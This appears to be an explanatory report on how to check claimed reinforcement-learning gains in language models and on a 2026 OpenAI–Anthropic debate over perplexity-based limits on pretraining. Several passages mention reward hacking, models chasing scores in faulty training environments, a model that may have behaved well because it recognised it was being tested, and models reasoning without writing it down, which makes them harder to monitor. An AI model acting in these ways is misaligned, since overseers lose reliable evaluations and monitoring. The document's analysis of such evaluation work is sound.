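A lab could also save money by identifying harmful training pressures early. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), whose team includes researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, introduces a formal method for measuring which pressures make a trait more common during reinforcement learning. If the measurements are reliable, a developer could fix the cause of a bad trait instead of trying to train it away afterwards.

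### A protocol for checking a claimed gain

Suppose a developer reports that a new reward has made a model better at reasoning. Pan and colleagues, whose survey covers more than 250 papers, explain why the score alone is poor evidence. It also depends on the algorithm, the training data and the way the evaluator samples answers, which makes reported gains "often difficult to interpret and even harder to reproduce". Combining the recommendations of Tu and colleagues with those of CAISI and the re-evaluation studies gives a fairly complete procedure:

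| Step | Error it catches | Main cost |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Test the starting model under the same conditions | Gains from extra attempts, a better prompt or a different grader | Another set of tests |
| Train with several random seeds | A lucky training run | Additional training runs |
| Report scores at several inference budgets | Gains that come from longer answers | Another set of tests for each budget |
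| Use new or private questions | Memorized answers | Writing and checking the questions |
| Try more than one model family | Effects peculiar to one base model | Repeating the whole experiment |
| Read transcripts | Reward hacking and faulty tests | Reviewers' time |
| Publish the cost of training and testing | Gains bought with more compute | Record-keeping |

Researchers have tried every one of these steps, though rarely all in one study.

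**Matched baselines.** Tu and colleagues want evaluators to give the trained and untrained models the same number of attempts, and to plot accuracy against that number instead of a single point. The plot would show whether the trained model's lead disappears as attempts increase. Shao and colleagues' control, training with random rewards, is another such baseline, although it requires extra training runs.

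A token limit may be enough to define the inference budget for a maths problem. An agent's result also depends on its tools, and CAISI asks benchmark developers to specify the tools and internet access.

**Model families.** The random-reward results are the best argument for testing on more than one model family. If Shao and colleagues had tested only Qwen, they might have concluded that random rewards improve mathematical reasoning in general. vigji's result with Olmo suggests that findings about a model's motives may not carry over to other families either.

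Evaluators must read more transcripts to find rarer problems. To have a 95% chance of seeing at least one case of an exploit that occurs in 1% of rollouts, a reviewer must read 299 randomly chosen transcripts, which takes about 50 hours at ten minutes each. An exploit that occurs in 0.2% of rollouts would require about 1,500 transcripts, or 250 hours. Automated review like CAISI's takes much less reviewer time, but it can miss cases.

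Tu and colleagues recommend checking the judge when a language model assigns the scores, because small changes, such as reordering the options, can shift its scores by as much as the gain under study. Evaluators can rephrase the judge's instructions, compare several judges and report how much the result changes.

Their protocol extends to training. An ordinary right-or-wrong reward gives 0 both for a wrong answer and for "I don't know", so a model never loses anything by guessing. Tu and colleagues would also reward well-supported answers and appropriate refusals, and consider ending a run early when the model's confidence grows faster than its accuracy. A simple version of such a reward gives 1 for a correct answer, 0 for declining and −c for a wrong one. Guessing then pays only if the chance of being right is above

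c ÷ (1 + c)

If the penalty c is 1, the model should decline whenever it is less than 50% sure, and if c is one third, whenever it is less than 25% sure. The developer still has to choose c carefully, because a harsh penalty could make the model decline difficult problems before it has learned to solve any of them.

### How the runs multiply

Suppose researchers want to compare a new reward with an established one and with random rewards. They use three model families and three training seeds:

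3 rewards × 3 families × 3 seeds = 27 training runs

They also test the three untrained models, which makes 30 models. With three inference budgets, 300 questions and eight attempts per question, the total is

30 models × 3 budgets × 300 questions × 8 attempts = 216,000 attempts

If each training run takes 4,000 GPU-hours, as in ScaleRL's tests of individual design choices, the 27 runs take 108,000 GPU-hours, slightly more than DeepSeek used for R1-Zero. At $2 per GPU-hour, they cost $216,000.

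The cost of testing depends on the task. With budgets of 4,000, 16,000 and 32,000 tokens, the models generate about 3.7 billion tokens if every answer uses its full budget. At an assumed 50 cents per million tokens, that costs about $1,900. If the questions were instead agent tasks at HAL's average price of just under $2 each, testing would cost about $400,000, nearly twice as much as training.

The most expensive choice is the number of families, because each one adds both training and testing. Additional budgets add only tests. Seeds are costly too, but nothing else can replace them. If scores vary between training runs with a standard deviation of 2 points, the standard error of the difference between two methods with S seeds each is

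2 × √(2 ÷ S)

or 2.8 points with one seed, 1.6 with three and 0.9 with ten. A gain of 3 points from single runs could easily be luck, however many questions the evaluator asks.

Testing new rewards in stages costs less. A team with ten new rewards could train each once on one model, along with the established reward, and run the full test only on the best one. That takes 11 + 27 = 38 training runs, compared with 108 for testing all ten fully. The full test must not reuse the winning run from the first round, because the best of ten noisy scores is probably too high. The first round may also eliminate a reward that improves slowly but would have won with longer training.

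### Limits based on pretraining loss

In November 2026, OpenAI published *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026), which proposed a measure of progress that doesn't depend on reinforcement learning. It argued that developers should compare their base models by perplexity, a measure of how uncertain a model is about the next token. Perplexity is the exponential of the pretraining loss. With natural logarithms, GPT-4o's loss of 0.904 corresponds to a perplexity of 2.47, about the uncertainty of choosing among two or three equally likely tokens. GPT-6.2 Astra's loss of 0.761 corresponds to a perplexity of 2.14.

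Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, wants developers to agree on "common limits" based on perplexity and other measurements. They would commit not to cross a limit until they could understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough to meet a specific milestone. According to 机器之心's summary of the case for perplexity, the measure reflects a broad range of abilities in one number and doesn't reach a ceiling as quickly as ordinary benchmarks. It can also give early warning of abilities that nobody has tested for, before reinforcement learning starts.

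The published data made the proposal look urgent. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, an analysis for METR, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) found that OpenAI's loss fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that. The step from GPT-6.2 Astra to an unreleased OpenAI model with a loss of 0.732 would have taken about 16 months at the old rate, but takes a little over two months at the new one.

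The measurements have weaknesses. OpenAI used text from its own code, which is unlikely to have leaked, but other companies can't test their models on it. Models also divide text into tokens differently, which affects the score. Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) mentions Ord's concern that the shape of the curve may be an artefact of measurement, and notes that OpenAI acknowledges using only a small amount of test text.

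Kaplan replied for Anthropic on 4 December, calling loss an excellent research tool but a poor basis for a limit. The most obvious drawback is that loss does not capture gains from reinforcement learning. GPT-4.5 had a loss of 0.876 and scored 137 on Anthropic's capability index, while o3 had a loss of 0.902 and scored 149. A limit of 0.89 would have blocked GPT-4.5 and allowed the more capable o3.

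Anthropic's models show the same thing, according to 机器之心. Claude Sonnet 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 all had a loss of about 0.279, but their index scores rose from 130 to 132.9 to 140.5. Most of that increase came with Sonnet 3.7, which could also reason at much greater length, so inference compute probably contributed to it along with better training. The objection holds either way, because a limit on loss would not have detected the increase.

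Don't Worry About the Vase points out that OpenAI's loss barely changed in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2. A limit on loss set just below GPT-4's level would therefore have allowed nearly all the progress that came from reasoning models. The same kind of limit would have been much more restrictive in 2026, when loss was falling quickly.

Kaplan also thinks developers could easily evade a limit on loss. A developer could change how it reduces the learning rate at the end of pretraining, or use a training objective other than next-token prediction, and end up with a worse loss but an equally good final model. Customers don't pay for low loss, so this would cost the company almost nothing. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, give the extreme example of a model that assigns zero probability to the letter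 Z. It would have infinite perplexity on any text containing that letter, but could still be extremely capable.

Kaplan argues that a capability index is harder to manipulate because a developer would have to make its product worse or lie about the results. But scores also depend on how much inference compute the evaluator allows, which creates a loophole, so a limit based on an index would need to specify the inference budget. Anthropic tested Claude in its best internal configuration and OpenAI's models in their public ones, so its chart doesn't compare them on equal terms.

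Kaplan's most contentious argument is that capping pretraining would push labs towards riskier training. They could apply much more reinforcement learning to smaller base models, and a single faulty training environment can teach a model to chase scores. 凤凰网科技's *OpenAI提议给AI设“限速牌”，Anthropic回应* (2026) reports that Anthropic has evidence of defective environments contributing to some recent incidents.

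To support this, Anthropic published misalignment scores from automated audits of four models that went through post-training at about the same time. Lower scores are better:

| Model | Misalignment score |
| --- | --- |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 3.19 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 3.10 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 2.79 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 2.67 |

Models built on larger and better base models behaved better. Kaplan calls the evidence preliminary, partly because Fable 5.2 was also the best at recognizing tests and may have behaved well for that reason. The comparison also doesn't test the central claim. To test it, Anthropic would have to train two models to the same capability, one with more pretraining and the other with more reinforcement learning, and audit both.

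A stronger base model is also harder to monitor, because it can do more without writing its reasoning down. OpenAI found that the range of tasks its models could do without written reasoning grew as loss fell. Kaplan acknowledges the problem but expects monitoring models to improve along with the models they monitor.

Larsen and colleagues, who write for the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, share several of these objections but still support a limit on perplexity. They think an independent body could fairly easily build a shared test set, and that auditors would notice blatant manipulation. They worry more that labs would keep discovering better algorithms without using them. If a company then broke the agreement, or the limit was relaxed, its models could improve very suddenly. They would therefore restrict research on pretraining algorithms too. They also think it plausible that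 existing base models are good enough for post-training alone to produce a superhuman AI researcher, in which case the perplexity limit would not work for long.

### What the labs would measure instead

The two companies' positions are closer than the argument suggests. Pachocki already includes "other measurements" in his proposal and names advances outside pretraining as one of its difficulties. Kaplan would keep loss as an early warning and add measures of finished models' capability, their ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research. Lorica (2026) likewise thinks in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that AI's share of development work and progress in monitoring deserve at least as much attention as performance.

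Each of these measures except loss would need something like the protocol above. An evaluator who tested at only one inference budget or overlooked reward hacking could place a model on the wrong side of a limit, and a company under commercial pressure would have reason to prefer a favorable result. Both companies have committed to embedded evaluators, who are outsiders with access similar to an employee's and can test models before release. Apollo Research has announced a pilot with OpenAI. Embedding could also give evaluators the access that METR said is needed to interpret a low cheating rate.

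Kaplan also supports a proposal by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to wait a set number of days before using a new model for AI research, so that evaluators have time to finish. According to 机器之心, Anthropic has postponed pretraining its next frontier model by at least six weeks to work on alignment and on protecting its model weights.
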